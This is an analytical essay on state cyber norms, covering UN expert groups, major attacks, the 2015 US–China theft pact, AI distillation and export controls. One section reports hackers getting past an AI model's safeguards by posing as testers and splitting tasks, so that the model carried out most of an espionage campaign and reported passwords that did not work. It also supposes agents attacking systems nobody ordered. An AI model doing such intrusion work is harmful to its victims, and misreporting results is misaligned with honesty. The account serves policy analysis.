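In June 2015, experts from 20 governments, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on eleven voluntary norms for how states should use computer networks. The UN General Assembly called on all members to be guided by them, and they are still the closest thing to worldwide rules on state hacking. Like the pledge on anti-satellite missile tests, the norms deal with behaviour and leave states free to build weapons. But it is much harder to establish who has broken them. The victim of a cyberattack may need months or years to build a case against another government.

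### How the expert groups reached agreement

Russia put the security of computer networks on the UN agenda in 1998. Samuel (2025) describes this as a response to perceived American dominance in military technology after the 1991 Gulf War. From 2004 the General Assembly set up a series of six small groups of governmental experts, which could issue substantive reports only by consensus. The first group failed because the permanent members of the Security Council disagreed and few other governments were interested. In 2010 the second group agreed on little more than the need to keep talking about norms.

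In 2013 the third group went much further, concluding that existing international law, and the UN Charter in particular, applies to what states do online. Until then a government could more easily argue that cyberspace was too new for any rules to cover it. The Charter forbids states from using force against each other and lets them defend themselves against armed attack. But the experts did not settle when a cyberattack counts as force or what a victim may do in response, and governments still disagree about both. *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices* (Khotcholava, 2026) reports that only 37 states had published a position on how the law applies by October 2026.

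The fourth group's report, the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015), adds that states must respect each other's sovereignty online and must not use proxies to break the law. It also notes the principles of humanity, necessity, proportionality and distinction. These principles come from the law of war. The group avoided naming that body of law, and the next group disagreed over it two years later.

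The eleven norms were the 2015 group's most important new work. The United States had pushed for the ones on critical infrastructure and emergency response teams, according to the Council on Foreign Relations analysis *The 2015 GGE Report*.

### What the norms ask of states

The norms ask for several different things:

- Two ask states to hold back. They should not damage critical infrastructure or attack emergency response teams.
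- One asks them not to let anyone use their territory for wrongful acts.
- Four concern precautions and rights. States should protect their own infrastructure, keep supply chains free of harmful hidden functions, encourage people to report software flaws responsibly, and respect human rights online.
- Three ask them to cooperate, both in general and by sharing information to prosecute criminals and terrorists, and to help when another state's infrastructure is under attack.
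- One asks them to weigh all the relevant information after an incident, including how hard attribution is.

Under the infrastructure norm, a state should not carry out or knowingly back a cyber operation that deliberately damages critical infrastructure or disrupts the services it provides to the public, if the operation would breach the state's duties under international law. The condition about international law greatly weakens the norm, because governments disagree about what international law forbids online. Each state also decides for itself which of its infrastructure is critical. The norm does not mention spying, so a state that copies files from a power company without disturbing the supply has probably not broken it.

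Emergency response teams contain attacks and get networks running again. Under the UN norm on these teams, states should not harm the teams' systems or knowingly support anyone who does, and they should not use their own teams for malicious activity abroad. This norm is clearer than the one on infrastructure because it has no condition about international law.

Under one norm, a state should not knowingly let anyone commit internationally wrongful acts from its territory through computer networks. Lawyers call this due diligence. A later expert group explained that a state that learns of such activity should take reasonable steps to end it, within its capacity, but need not monitor all activity on its networks. Governments disagree about whether this is already a legal duty. *Rules, norms and principles of responsible State behaviour* (Kastelic, 2026), a study from the UN's disarmament research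 institute, lists the European Union and Iran among those who think it is, and Israel among those who consider it voluntary.

### From the collapse of 2017 to a permanent forum

The fifth expert group ended in June 2017 without a report because its members could not agree on text about self-defence, countermeasures and the law of war. Cuba's expert objected that such text would legitimise military operations in cyberspace. The American expert, Michele Markoff, answered that governments unwilling to say how the law applies seemed to want freedom to act without limits.

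The next year the General Assembly created two bodies to do much the same work. Russia and its partners had proposed an open-ended working group, which any UN member could join, while the United States and its allies backed another small expert group. In 2021 both bodies reached consensus and reaffirmed the 2015 norms, which avoided two competing sets of rules. The working group let all UN members accept norms that only 20 countries had written. The expert group added guidance on carrying out each norm. It also noted that international humanitarian law, the modern name for the law of war, applies in armed conflicts, and stressed that saying so did not encourage conflict. This settled part of the 2017 dispute, at least on paper.

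A second working group met from 2021 to 2025. Dominioni and Persi Paoli (2026), in *Introduction*, counted 3,210 statements by states over its 11 sessions. Kastelic found that more than 800 of these concerned norms. Governments proposed several new norms, including some on AI, but did not agree on any of them. They also could not finish a voluntary checklist of practical steps for carrying out the existing norms, which the group's chair, Burhan Gafoor of Singapore, had drafted at their request. Russia, Iran, Cuba and the United States were among those that opposed the checklist or had reservations about it.

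The group's main practical results were a directory of government contacts for cyber incidents and an agreement on a permanent successor, the Global Mechanism. On 11 July 2025 the group adopted its *Final report of the open-ended working group* (United Nations, 2025), which set out the new forum's design. Governments now have one place to discuss the subject and no longer have to renew a temporary group every few years. The consensus came unusually early on the last day. Global Partners Digital (2025), a group that promotes human rights online, suggested that the text might simply be the lowest common denominator.

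### The Global Mechanism in 2026

The mechanism holds a week of plenary meetings and a week of working-group meetings each year, and will review its work every five years. An organisational session in March elected the Salvadoran ambassador Egriselda López as chair but ended without agreement on an agenda. Russia and Iran wanted changes, according to Digital Watch's *3rd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism*.

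The first full session, from 20 to 24 July, adopted the agenda. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a summary of the meetings, shows that much of the remaining disagreement was about procedure. López named Australia and Egypt to lead the working group on emerging threats, and Malaysia and the Netherlands to lead the group on helping countries build their defences. Nicaragua and Venezuela argued that member states should have chosen the leaders. Some governments also objected to letting certain outside organisations attend, while others complained that these objections kept out useful expertise. NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) reports that Russia again pressed for binding agreements.

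It is too early to call the mechanism a failure, since its working groups were not due to meet until 7 December. But its members chose to decide by consensus, the same rule that stopped the earlier group from adopting any new norms. Global Partners Digital (2026) warned in April that if governments took consensus to mean unanimity, the mechanism could face the same frustrations.

### Whether to write a treaty

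Russia wants a binding convention and, with partners including Belarus, Cuba and North Korea, has circulated a concept for one at the UN since 2023. In the United Nations' *Compendium of statements in explanation of position* (2025), it called the "automatic and unconditional application" of existing international law to cyberspace unacceptable. This position is hard to reconcile with the 2013 and 2015 reports, which Russian experts had agreed to.

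Russia has also argued that voluntary norms benefit only the states with the most advanced cyber capabilities. The argument is weaker coming from Russia, which is one of those states. Iran and Cuba questioned the legitimacy of norms that a small group had written. Cuba also thinks that applying the law of war to cyberspace means tacitly accepting armed conflict there, when governments should be trying to keep computer networks peaceful.

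The United States and European governments say that existing law and the eleven norms are enough, and that the problem is that states do not comply. They would rather explain how current rules apply and help poorer countries carry them out. A new treaty could weaken the 2013 finding by implying that the law had gaps until states ratified the treaty. Many Western governments also suspect that a treaty on what Russia calls "information security" would help governments justify controls on online speech.

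Many countries don't fit into either camp. South Africa, Brazil and Singapore told the working group that states could carry out existing norms and develop new rules at the same time. China said the same, but it also joined Russia and nine other countries in a statement regretting the lack of progress on binding rules. Egypt wants more discussion of existing law while keeping the option of a treaty. The 2025 report accommodates all sides by noting the "possibility of future elaboration of additional binding obligations, if appropriate".

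A treaty would make some violations easier to condemn, because the violator could not reply that the rule was voluntary. But it would not make them easier to detect, because cyber weapons are in what Vaynman and Volpe call the dead zone. A victim would still have to show who attacked it.

### Three tests of the infrastructure norm

Hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in western and central Ukraine on 23 December 2015, the same day that, according to United Nations records, the General Assembly adopted its resolution on the norms. The hackers had spent months inside the networks of three regional power companies. They took over the computers that operators used to control the grid and opened circuit breakers at substations while staff watched. They also wiped computers and flooded a call centre with calls so that customers could not report the outage. Workers restored power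 within hours, largely by going to the substations and closing the breakers by hand.

The damage was deliberate, and the infrastructure was clearly critical. Ukraine's security service blamed Russia within days. American investigators visited early in 2016 and published technical findings, but did not name a culprit. In July 2020 the European Union imposed sanctions on a unit of Russian military intelligence, partly for this attack. In October 2020, almost five years after the power cuts, the US Justice Department charged six officers of the same unit. By then hackers had attacked the grid again, cutting power to part of Kyiv in December 2016. Russia denies involvement.

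The NotPetya malware began to spread on 27 June 2017, days after the fifth UN expert group ended without agreement. The attackers hid it in an update to accounting software that many Ukrainian firms used to file their taxes. It looked like ransomware, but victims who paid had no practical way of recovering their files. It copied itself across networks and soon reached companies far from Ukraine, including the Danish shipping line Maersk and the American drug maker Merck. A White House estimate put the total damage at more than $10 billion.

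Ukraine again accused Russia within days. Britain and the United States did the same in February 2018, and several allies joined them. The United States imposed sanctions in March, and the European sanctions and American charges of 2020 also covered NotPetya. Russia denied responsibility. If Russia was behind it, the attack on Ukrainian banks, hospitals and government offices breached the infrastructure norm. But the norm covers intentional damage, and much of the damage outside Ukraine may have been accidental, so the costliest cyberattack on record may fall partly outside the norm. A lawyer could still argue that such harm is foreseeable when someone releases a program that spreads by itself.

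In May 2023 Microsoft and the cybersecurity agencies of the United States and four allies exposed Volt Typhoon, a hacking group they linked to the Chinese state. The group had broken into American communications, energy, transport and water networks. It mostly used tools already installed on the victims' computers, which made it hard to notice. In February 2024 American agencies reported that it had kept its access to some networks for at least five years. The information it collected had little obvious intelligence value, and the agencies concluded that China was preparing to disrupt these services in a major crisis or war.

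China denied this and suggested that the hackers were a criminal gang. In the best-known American response, the FBI obtained a court's permission and removed the group's malware from hundreds of small-office routers that the group had been using to hide its traffic.

Volt Typhoon is the most awkward of these cases for the norms. As far as is publicly known, the intruders had not damaged or impaired anything, so they had not clearly broken the infrastructure norm, even if they wanted the ability to break it later. China is unlikely to be the only country that does this. In 2019 The New York Times reported that the United States had placed potentially damaging code in Russia's power grid. A norm against preparing such attacks would close the gap, but preparation is hard to tell from espionage, and the norm would also apply to the countries that now complain about Volt Typhoon.

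### Are norms without enforcement empty?

Critics of the norms can point to Russia, which, if the Western attribution is correct, helped to write the infrastructure norm and broke it within six months. No UN body can rule that a state has violated a norm or punish it for doing so. The sanctions and criminal charges came from individual governments and the European Union, which acted under their own laws and could have done so without the norms. Each government can also decide for itself what the norms mean, so they do little to deter a state that wants to attack a rival's grid.

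Defenders answer that states break binding laws too, and that the norms at least give governments a common standard for accusing an attacker, which makes it easier to act together. When the European Union blamed Russia for the Viasat attack in 2022, it said that Russia had gone against expectations that all UN members, including Russia, had set. This made it hard for Russia to dismiss the standard as a Western invention, though it could still deny the attack.

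Attribution has also become faster. The United States took almost five years to bring its first charges over the Ukrainian power cuts, but it blamed Russia for NotPetya in under eight months and for the Viasat attack in 75 days. However, better forensics and a war in Europe may explain most of the change. The four-sentence White House statement on NotPetya did not mention the UN norms, so the norms were hardly essential to that joint accusation.

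The public record seems to support both the defenders' claim that norms help states make accusations and the critics' claim that there is little sign of restraint. Counting attacks cannot show whether norms restrain states, because nobody can count the attacks that governments decided against. Internal records showing that officials cancelled or narrowed an operation because of a norm would be better evidence. Declassified papers have shown why the superpowers accepted a ban on weapons in orbit, but similar papers on recent cyber operations may be decades away.

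In the meantime, the most telling evidence would be which governments make accusations and whom they accuse. The governments that jointly blamed Russia and China were mostly American allies, which might have supported Washington even without the norms. If countries such as Brazil or India joined in and cited the norms as their reason, alliance loyalty could not explain it. Evidence that governments apply the norms to their friends would also count in the norms' favour. If governments only accuse rivals, the critics' view that the norms are a political tool becomes more convincing.

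### Intrusions run by AI agents

In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Anthropic's model Claude as an agent in an espionage campaign against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had broken into a small number of them. The hackers told Claude that they were security testers and gave it the work in small, innocent-looking pieces. Claude looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and sorted through stolen data. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation. Some of the passwords Claude reported finding did not work. China rejected the accusation.

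Agents like this could make attribution harder. Investigators often recognise a group by its habits, such as the code it reuses or the hours it works. An agent can write new code for each victim and work at any hour, and any habits it has may come from a model that thousands of other people also use. Investigators have also treated a large, skilled operation as a sign of state involvement, but that inference is weaker when a small criminal group can use software for the skilled work. In their 2025 report, UN members had already noted that AI models make it easier for newcomers to carry out malicious activity.

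However, the attackers were using Anthropic's service, so the company could see what they asked the model to do, which is more than most victims learn about an intruder. Governments trying to establish who was responsible for an attack may therefore come to depend on AI companies for evidence. The 2015 experts said that states should substantiate their accusations, but outside researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little for them to check its account. An attacker who runs a freely available model on its own computers would leave no record with an AI company.

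The norm on territory is even harder to apply. Suppose a hacker in one country directs a model in a second country to break into a hospital in a third. The norm might apply to both the first and the second country, but only if they know about the attack and it counts as an internationally wrongful act. Espionage alone may not count as one, since international law has no clear general ban on it. (The 2015 agreement between the United States and China covered only theft for commercial gain.) The second country's government may also not know about the attack until the company running the model reports it. If that government is expected to take reasonable steps, it could have to require AI companies to look for misuse and report it, which goes well beyond responding to another state's complaint.

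Speed makes this worse because the norms rely on a victim being able to ask another government for help and on that government having time to respond. An agent making many requests a second may finish its operation before a diplomat finds the right person to call. It may also break into a system that nobody told it to attack. The infrastructure norm covers activity that a state conducts or knowingly supports, and states have not agreed whether an agent's unordered actions count as either.

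Governments are discussing the problem. UNIDIR notes that speakers at the July 2026 session described AI as a "force multiplier" that finds software flaws automatically and speeds up attacks. South Africa and Bangladesh had earlier proposed new norms to address AI. Russia objects to treating AI as a separate topic, which it says would widen the technological gap between countries. The working group on emerging threats, due to meet for the first time in December, can draft recommendations on AI, but the plenary must approve them by consensus.

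## The 2015 US–China agreement on commercial cyber theft

On 25 September 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that their governments would not hack companies to steal trade secrets for the benefit of other companies. The agreement was between two rivals and covered a single kind of hacking, unlike the UN norms, and the United States had threatened sanctions beforehand. Break-ins by suspected Chinese groups fell sharply around that time, though they had begun to decline more than a year earlier. By the end of 2018, the United States was accusing China of breaking its promise.

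### What the two governments promised

In 2015, the United States and China each agreed not to "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of trade secrets and other intellectual property by hacking, with the aim of giving companies or commercial sectors a competitive advantage (The White House, *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States*, 2015). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the same pledge in its *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015).

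The promise covers a theft only if a government carries it out or knowingly supports it, and only if the aim is to help business. It does not cover stealing fighter aircraft plans for an air force or reading a foreign minister's email. Nor does it cover a criminal who sells stolen designs without the government's knowledge. According to the White House's *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015), Xi told Obama that he could not guarantee the behaviour of 1.3 billion people, and Obama accepted this.

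The Chinese list also contains a broader statement in a passage on technology trade. It covers the misappropriation of trade secrets by any means and adds that companies should not use "illegal methods" to gain commercial benefits.

Under the agreement, each government would respond to the other's requests for help with investigations. Senior officials would meet twice a year to review how well this was working, and the governments would use a hotline to deal with disputes over the requests. The agreement did not provide for inspections or set a penalty.

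### Why the United States singled out commercial theft

Obama said at the news conference that the United States did not hack for commercial gain, so it could make the promise without giving anything up, but a ban on all cyber espionage would have meant giving up a great deal. Earlier in 2015, American officials had discovered that hackers, probably working for China, had taken the personnel records of more than 21 million people from a US government agency. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, said the United States would not have hesitated to do the same. American officials expected governments to spy on each other, but they thought a government that stole from a private company to help its competitor was distorting trade.

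China had less reason to accept the distinction. The state owns many of China's largest companies, and its leaders regard economic development as part of national security. Chinese officials also denied that their government hacked companies, and described China as a victim of hacking.

The United States lost some of its leverage in June 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, leaked documents about American surveillance. The first stories appeared just before Obama was due to raise Chinese hacking with Xi at a summit in California. Later stories reported that the NSA had spied on the Chinese telecoms company Huawei and the Brazilian oil company Petrobras. American officials replied that they did not pass such information to American firms. That may have been true, but the Chinese government could easily see the rule against commercial theft as one the United States had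 written to fit its own practices.

### Indictments and the threat of sanctions

On 19 May 2014, the US Justice Department announced charges against five officers of Unit 61398 of the Chinese army, its first charges against state employees for this kind of hacking. The department's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations* lists five companies and a trade union as victims, and 31 counts covering 2006 to 2014.

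The allegations were unusually specific about who stood to gain. One officer allegedly stole Westinghouse's designs for pipes and their supports while the company was building four nuclear reactors in China. Another allegedly took thousands of files from the solar company SolarWorld, including production costs and letters from its lawyers about a trade dispute with Chinese manufacturers. The unit had also assigned an officer to do programming work for a Chinese state-owned company, which included building a secret database of intelligence on the iron and steel industries.

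After the United States charged PLA officers with hacking, China summoned the American ambassador and suspended cooperation on cyber issues (Tandon, 2014, *US files first charges on hacking, infuriating China*). The officers were in China and have never stood trial. But the Council on Foreign Relations' *Indictment of PLA officers* describes the charges as part of a wider American effort to establish a norm against commercial cyber espionage, and that effort did not depend on a conviction.

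Sanctions were a more practical threat. In April 2015 Obama signed an order that let the government freeze the property of people and companies involved in serious hacking, including the theft of trade secrets. At the end of August, newspapers reported that officials were preparing to use it against Chinese companies. Xi, who was due in Washington within weeks, sent a senior security official, Meng Jianzhu, ahead for several days of talks on hacking. On 16 September, Obama told American business leaders that his government was preparing measures to show China it was more than "mildly upset".

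The United States did not impose the sanctions. When asked after the summit whether he was satisfied, Obama said the question was "are words followed by actions", and that he could still impose sanctions for past or future hacking.

### What FireEye counted

The most detailed public evidence comes from *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report that the American security company FireEye published nine months after the agreement. FireEye reviewed its records from early 2013 to mid-2016 and found 262 cases in which one of 72 suspected Chinese groups had entered a victim's network. Of these, 182 were in the United States and the rest were in 25 other countries.

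FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) reports that monthly intrusions fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016. The decline began in mid-2014. Intrusions dropped again shortly before Xi's visit, and FireEye thought he or his officials might have arranged that drop to avoid embarrassment.

The hacking continued after the agreement. Between September 2015 and June 2016, 13 groups broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. One group spent months inside an American technology company and gathered data on navigation software, apparently to steal it. In April and May 2016, three groups broke into four companies that make semiconductors or the chemicals used in them, though FireEye did not see them steal anything.

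The figures have several weaknesses. FireEye knew only of break-ins that its products and investigators found. It had about 3,100 customers in 67 countries in June 2015 (Weedon 2015, *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*), and they were not a random sample of companies. The national security blog emptywheel complained that FireEye did not show where the decline had occurred, and pointed out that the latest figures might rise as companies discovered old break-ins. Such late discoveries could affect the figures for the months after the agreement, but they are a poor explanation for a decline that was already under way in 2014.

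FireEye's chart shows how many intrusions were active in each month, so a six-month intrusion presumably counts six times. Part of the decline may therefore reflect victims evicting hackers sooner. FireEye told investors that its investigations were getting shorter and smaller, according to IBTimes UK's *Decline in Chinese hacking causes cybersecurity firm FireEye to slash jobs*. The company also cut its 2016 revenue forecast by roughly a tenth. That cut makes it less likely that FireEye exaggerated the decline to win business, although the decline in Chinese hacking was also a convenient excuse for a bad quarter.

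The biggest problem with FireEye's figures is that they include ordinary espionage, which the agreement allowed, so they are not a count of violations. FireEye could sometimes guess an intrusion's purpose from its target, but stolen navigation technology could help either an army or a manufacturer, and FireEye could not see who used the data afterwards.

### Why the intrusions fell

The agreement cannot have caused a decline that started more than a year before it, so at most it helped keep the numbers down. Sanger (2016) wrote in *Chinese Curb Cyberattacks on U.S. Interests, Report Finds* that American intelligence officials largely agreed with FireEye's view of what had happened.

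The indictments fit the timing better, since they came just before the decline began. But Xi was also reorganising Chinese hacking at about that time. In February 2014 he took charge of a new central body for internet security. His anti-corruption campaign, which targeted officials who used state resources for their own purposes, would also have made it riskier for military hackers to take private work. The largest military change, which put cyber operations under a new Strategic Support Force, came only on 31 December 2015, too late to have started the decline.

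FireEye attributed the decline to Xi's reforms, the public exposure of Chinese groups and American pressure, but did not estimate how much each mattered. FireEye's chief executive, Kevin Mandia, also mentioned the threat of sanctions and said all these pressures had contributed, according to NDTV. It is hard to separate their effects using a single decline in one country. American pressure probably mattered, because it gave Xi a reason to rein in commercial hacking when he was already tightening control over the hackers.

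Some groups may have become harder to detect. FireEye knew of one that had replaced its tools after a report exposed them, but it saw no coordinated change of methods. It also found a group that had stopped attacking American organisations and was instead breaking into companies and agencies in Taiwan, India and Japan, so the fall in that group's American intrusions reflected a change of targets rather than better concealment.

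### How the agreement broke down

At first the follow-up talks went fairly well. Officials met in December 2015, June 2016 and December 2016. China sent senior leaders to the June meeting even though the US Secretary of Homeland Security had to pull out. In 2017 the Trump administration replaced the talks with a dialogue on law enforcement and cybersecurity. It met that October, and both governments said they would keep to the 2015 promises. There is no public record of a second meeting.

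In March 2018 the US Trade Representative, who was investigating Chinese trade practices, concluded that China had supported the hacking of American companies for more than a decade. An update in November found that this was continuing. That month Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said China was well beyond the bounds of the agreement.

The US criminal charges of 2018 are uneven evidence of whether China kept the agreement. In October the Justice Department charged two Chinese intelligence officers and eight others over the theft of aircraft engine technology, but the alleged hacking ended in May 2015, before the agreement. The charges of 20 December are more relevant because they cover alleged hacking that continued into 2018. Prosecutors accused two men of working with China's Ministry of State Security to break into companies that manage other firms' computer systems, and of using that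 access to reach the clients. The United States and Britain said China had broken its commitments. China's foreign ministry accused the United States of inventing facts and said the Chinese government had never taken part in or supported the theft of commercial secrets.

The December charges make the stealth explanation more plausible. A company hacked through its IT contractor may not notice for a long time, and would not appear in FireEye's count until then. Part of the apparent success of 2016 may therefore reflect hacking that nobody had found yet.

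By 2018 the threat behind the agreement had also changed. In 2015 China could hope to avoid sanctions by hacking fewer companies. But hacking was only one of many complaints that led to the tariffs the United States began imposing in July 2018, so China could not have escaped them by keeping this promise alone. This can't be the whole explanation, because some of the alleged hacking came before the tariffs, but it suggests that a penalty has to depend on the behaviour it is meant to change.

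The agreement offers modest support for narrow bargains. The two governments could agree because they left out most espionage, and China had an immediate reason to agree because sanctions would have hurt companies that did business abroad. Perhaps two years of partial restraint followed, some of which might have happened anyway.

### Would a similar bargain work for distillation?

The United States now accuses Chinese companies of taking technology from American AI developers by a different method, distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a more capable one. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI say that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and three other companies made millions of requests to American models, often through intermediaries that hid where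 the requests came from.

China's commerce ministry called the US claims about AI distillation groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

The 2015 promise probably does not cover this. The agencies say only that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", which does not establish that the government supported them. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), found that the government encourages distillation but does not tell companies to use American models.

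It is also unclear whether distillation is theft. The companies allegedly broke the developers' terms of use, but they did so by collecting answers from a service rather than by breaking into a network and copying files. Distillation is not illegal in itself, as Reuters notes, so even the broader Chinese text of 2015, which refers to "illegal methods", may not apply. At talks in Chengdu in July 2026, Chinese officials said they were open to acting where distillation amounted to intellectual-property theft, but they made no concrete commitment.

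The distinction between commercial and security purposes is the hardest part of the 2015 agreement to apply to AI. A company that distils a model to sell a cheaper product clearly has a commercial motive, but the American agencies also argue that distillation improves China's military and its ability to carry out cyberattacks. The same model can serve both purposes, because a bank or an intelligence agency can use a system that writes good software. If the 2015 exception for national security applied, China could claim it for almost any capable model. Without the exception, the United States would be asking for a much broader promise than the one it got from Xi.

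A rule about conduct might be easier to write. The two governments could, for example, promise to act against companies that use false identities or hidden intermediaries to collect a model's answers in bulk. Nobody would have to establish what the resulting model was for, and AI developers could supply some of the evidence from their own records. China could still reasonably object that it would be helping to enforce a ban on its own companies, since American developers restrict access from China.

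The United States can certainly impose penalties. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences intended to limit Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres. Moonshot expects the time between its major models to double from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely, according to anonymous sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Safeguards at American companies also work without China's consent, and one source said that better safeguards had helped to delay a new model from Z.AI, another of the accused companies.

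However, the United States restricts chips mainly to slow China's progress in AI, and it would want to do so even if distillation stopped. Chinese companies therefore have little reason to think that restraint would get them more computing power. The presidents agreed in September 2026 on a channel for AI safety, but the dispute over chips was still open after they met again on 19 November, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). A closer equivalent to the 2015 threat would be a threat to put individual companies on the Entity List, the US trade blacklist, with a clear way for them to avoid it. The United States could still make that threat, because as of mid-October it had not listed any Chinese model developer over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

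## Export controls on satellites, hacking tools and AI

The American chip rules follow earlier attempts to control dual-use technologies by restricting exports. From 1999 to 2014 the United States treated every commercial satellite as a weapon for export purposes, and in 2013 41 countries agreed to require licences for exports of some hacking tools. The satellite rules kept American satellites out of China but didn't stop the Chinese space programme, and the first version of the hacking rules threatened the work of people who defend computers. AI chips have been easier to control than satellites or hacking tools, but AI models may be as hard to contain as hacking tools.

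### Why satellites became munitions

The United States has two main export control lists. The State Department runs the Munitions List under the strict International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), and the Commerce Department runs a looser list for dual-use goods. Commercial satellites were mostly on the Munitions List from 1976 until 1996, when President Bill Clinton's administration moved them to the Commerce list.

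In February of that year, a Chinese Long March rocket exploded and destroyed a satellite made by the American company Loral. Insurers wanted someone outside China to confirm the cause, so Loral chaired a review committee that included its competitor Hughes. The committee interviewed more than 100 Chinese engineers and technicians and produced over 200 pages of data and analysis, according to *China*, a 2003 Congressional Research Service report. Loral admitted that the committee had given China a report before consulting the State Department, but insisted that China had found the fault, a bad solder joint, without help. Critics feared that the committee's advice would make China's long-range missiles more accurate and reliable, because they used the same boosters as the Long March rockets.

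In 1998 Congress ordered satellites back onto the Munitions List from March 1999 and took away the president's power to remove them. Loral later agreed to pay $20 million to settle the case, and Hughes and its new owner, Boeing, agreed to pay $32 million. The new law did not really address the violations. *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”* (Hoffner, 2020) explains that they mainly concerned the rocket, which the companies' satellite licences had never covered. Sharing information about the rocket without permission was already illegal.

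### The dispute over lost sales

The rules delayed far more sales than they blocked. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007) surveyed 202 American space businesses and found that the government had denied fewer than 1% of ITAR applications between 2003 and 2006. But getting permission to share technical information with a foreign customer took more than three months on average. Companies reported losing $2.35 billion in foreign sales over those four years, mainly because of delays. The American share of world revenue from making satellites fell from 63% in 1996–98 to 42% in 2002–06.

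In 2002 the French company Alcatel began to advertise "ITAR-free" satellites, which supposedly had no parts that needed an American licence. Customers could therefore launch them on Chinese rockets. Alcatel's market share rose from around 10% in 1998 to over 20% in 2004, according to The Space Review. The Space Review also estimates that American manufacturers had lost between $2.5 billion and $6 billion since 1999, mainly because of ITAR.

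Other researchers doubt that the controls caused most of the decline. *Export Controls and the U.S. Defense Industrial Base* (Van Atta, Bittmann and colleagues, 2008), a study for the Pentagon, examined sales of satellites for high orbits, which made up most of the export market. The American share fell from 68% in 1995–99 to 58% in 2000–06, but so few satellites were launched each year that the share could jump from 37% in 2005 to 75% in 2006. The stricter rules also arrived during a worldwide slump, after European companies had entered the market aggressively. The study found only one major buyer, Canada's Telesat, that had permanently left American manufacturers. The satellite operator Arabsat blamed ITAR for its decision not to buy American satellites, but it had never bought one before the change either.

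Hoffner adds that the American share had reached 69% by 2013, when ITAR still applied. The usual comparison also has a timing problem, because the industry records revenue in the year of launch, often three years or more after the order. Much of the revenue from 1996–98 therefore came from satellites ordered under ITAR. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry “Deep Dive” Assessment* (2014) still repeated the comparison and left out the later recovery. The best-selling ITAR-free satellite turned out to contain American parts for which the suppliers had failed to get licences. Its manufacturer had dropped the whole range by 2013.

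The sceptics have the stronger case on market share, although the United States might have sold still more without the controls. But the security benefits are no better established than the commercial losses. In their *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012), the Departments of Defense and State told Congress that keeping widely available satellites on the Munitions List brought "no noticeable benefit to national security", because buyers could get similar satellites elsewhere. The United States was the only spacefaring country that treated all commercial satellites as munitions. When foreign companies avoided American parts, the US government also learned less about what other countries were building.

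Van Atta and colleagues concluded that if the aim was to keep China behind, the policy had failed, and that it had probably encouraged other governments to build up their own industries. But China might have advanced faster without the controls, and Hoffner calls for research on how much they slowed it.

In a law for the 2013 fiscal year, Congress gave the president back the power to move satellites off the Munitions List. Most commercial communications satellites left the list on 10 November 2014, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *Export Controls*. Wolf (2014), a Commerce Department official, explains in the presentation *Space Export Controls Update* that the same law banned their export to China. The reform therefore made it easier to sell satellites to allies while keeping the restriction on China, which had prompted the controls.

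### The Wassenaar rule on intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of countries that agree on lists of military and dual-use goods for which exporters should need a licence. Its members include the United States, Russia and most of the European Union, but not China. The lists are not legally binding, and each government applies them through its own laws. *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (Hinck, 2018) traces the rule on hacking tools to the Arab Spring uprisings that began in 2010, which revealed that repressive governments were using Western software to spy on dissidents. Britain and France negotiated the rule in 2013.

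The entry defined "intrusion software" as software that avoids detection by monitoring tools or defeats a device's protections, and that also either extracts data or changes the way a program normally runs so that it carries out instructions from outside. The controls applied to products for operating, delivering or communicating with intrusion software, such as the systems that spyware companies sell to police forces, and to the technology for developing it, but the software itself needed no licence.

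This definition also fits much of the code that researchers write to test security. Suppose an American researcher finds a flaw in a German company's browser. To prove the flaw is real, the researcher writes a short program that gets past the browser's protections and makes the browser run new instructions. Sending the program to Germany with an explanation of how it works could count as exporting technology for developing intrusion software. The researcher might have to wait for a licence, and criminals could use the flaw in the meantime. Under American rules, showing the program to a foreign colleague in the same office could also require a licence.

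Security companies such as Symantec and FireEye argued that the definition was broad enough to cover legitimate protective products, some of which change how other programs run. Just Security, a law and policy journal, warned that a rule aimed at spyware could also catch automatic updaters.

The American draft made these problems worse. In May 2015, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) proposed to control products that companies use to test their own networks by attacking them. It also removed exemptions for widely sold software and made no exception for security research. The Commerce Department withdrew the draft after receiving many objections. In December 2016, American negotiators failed to persuade the other Wassenaar members to narrow the entry, but they succeeded a year later.

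The 2017 text limits the software control to products "specially designed" for the command and control of intrusion software. It exempts updates that a system's owner has authorised. Researchers can also share technology without a licence when reporting a flaw or responding to an attack. This last exemption removed much of the burden on researchers, but because it depends on why people share information, officials may now have to judge whether a claim of defensive use is genuine.

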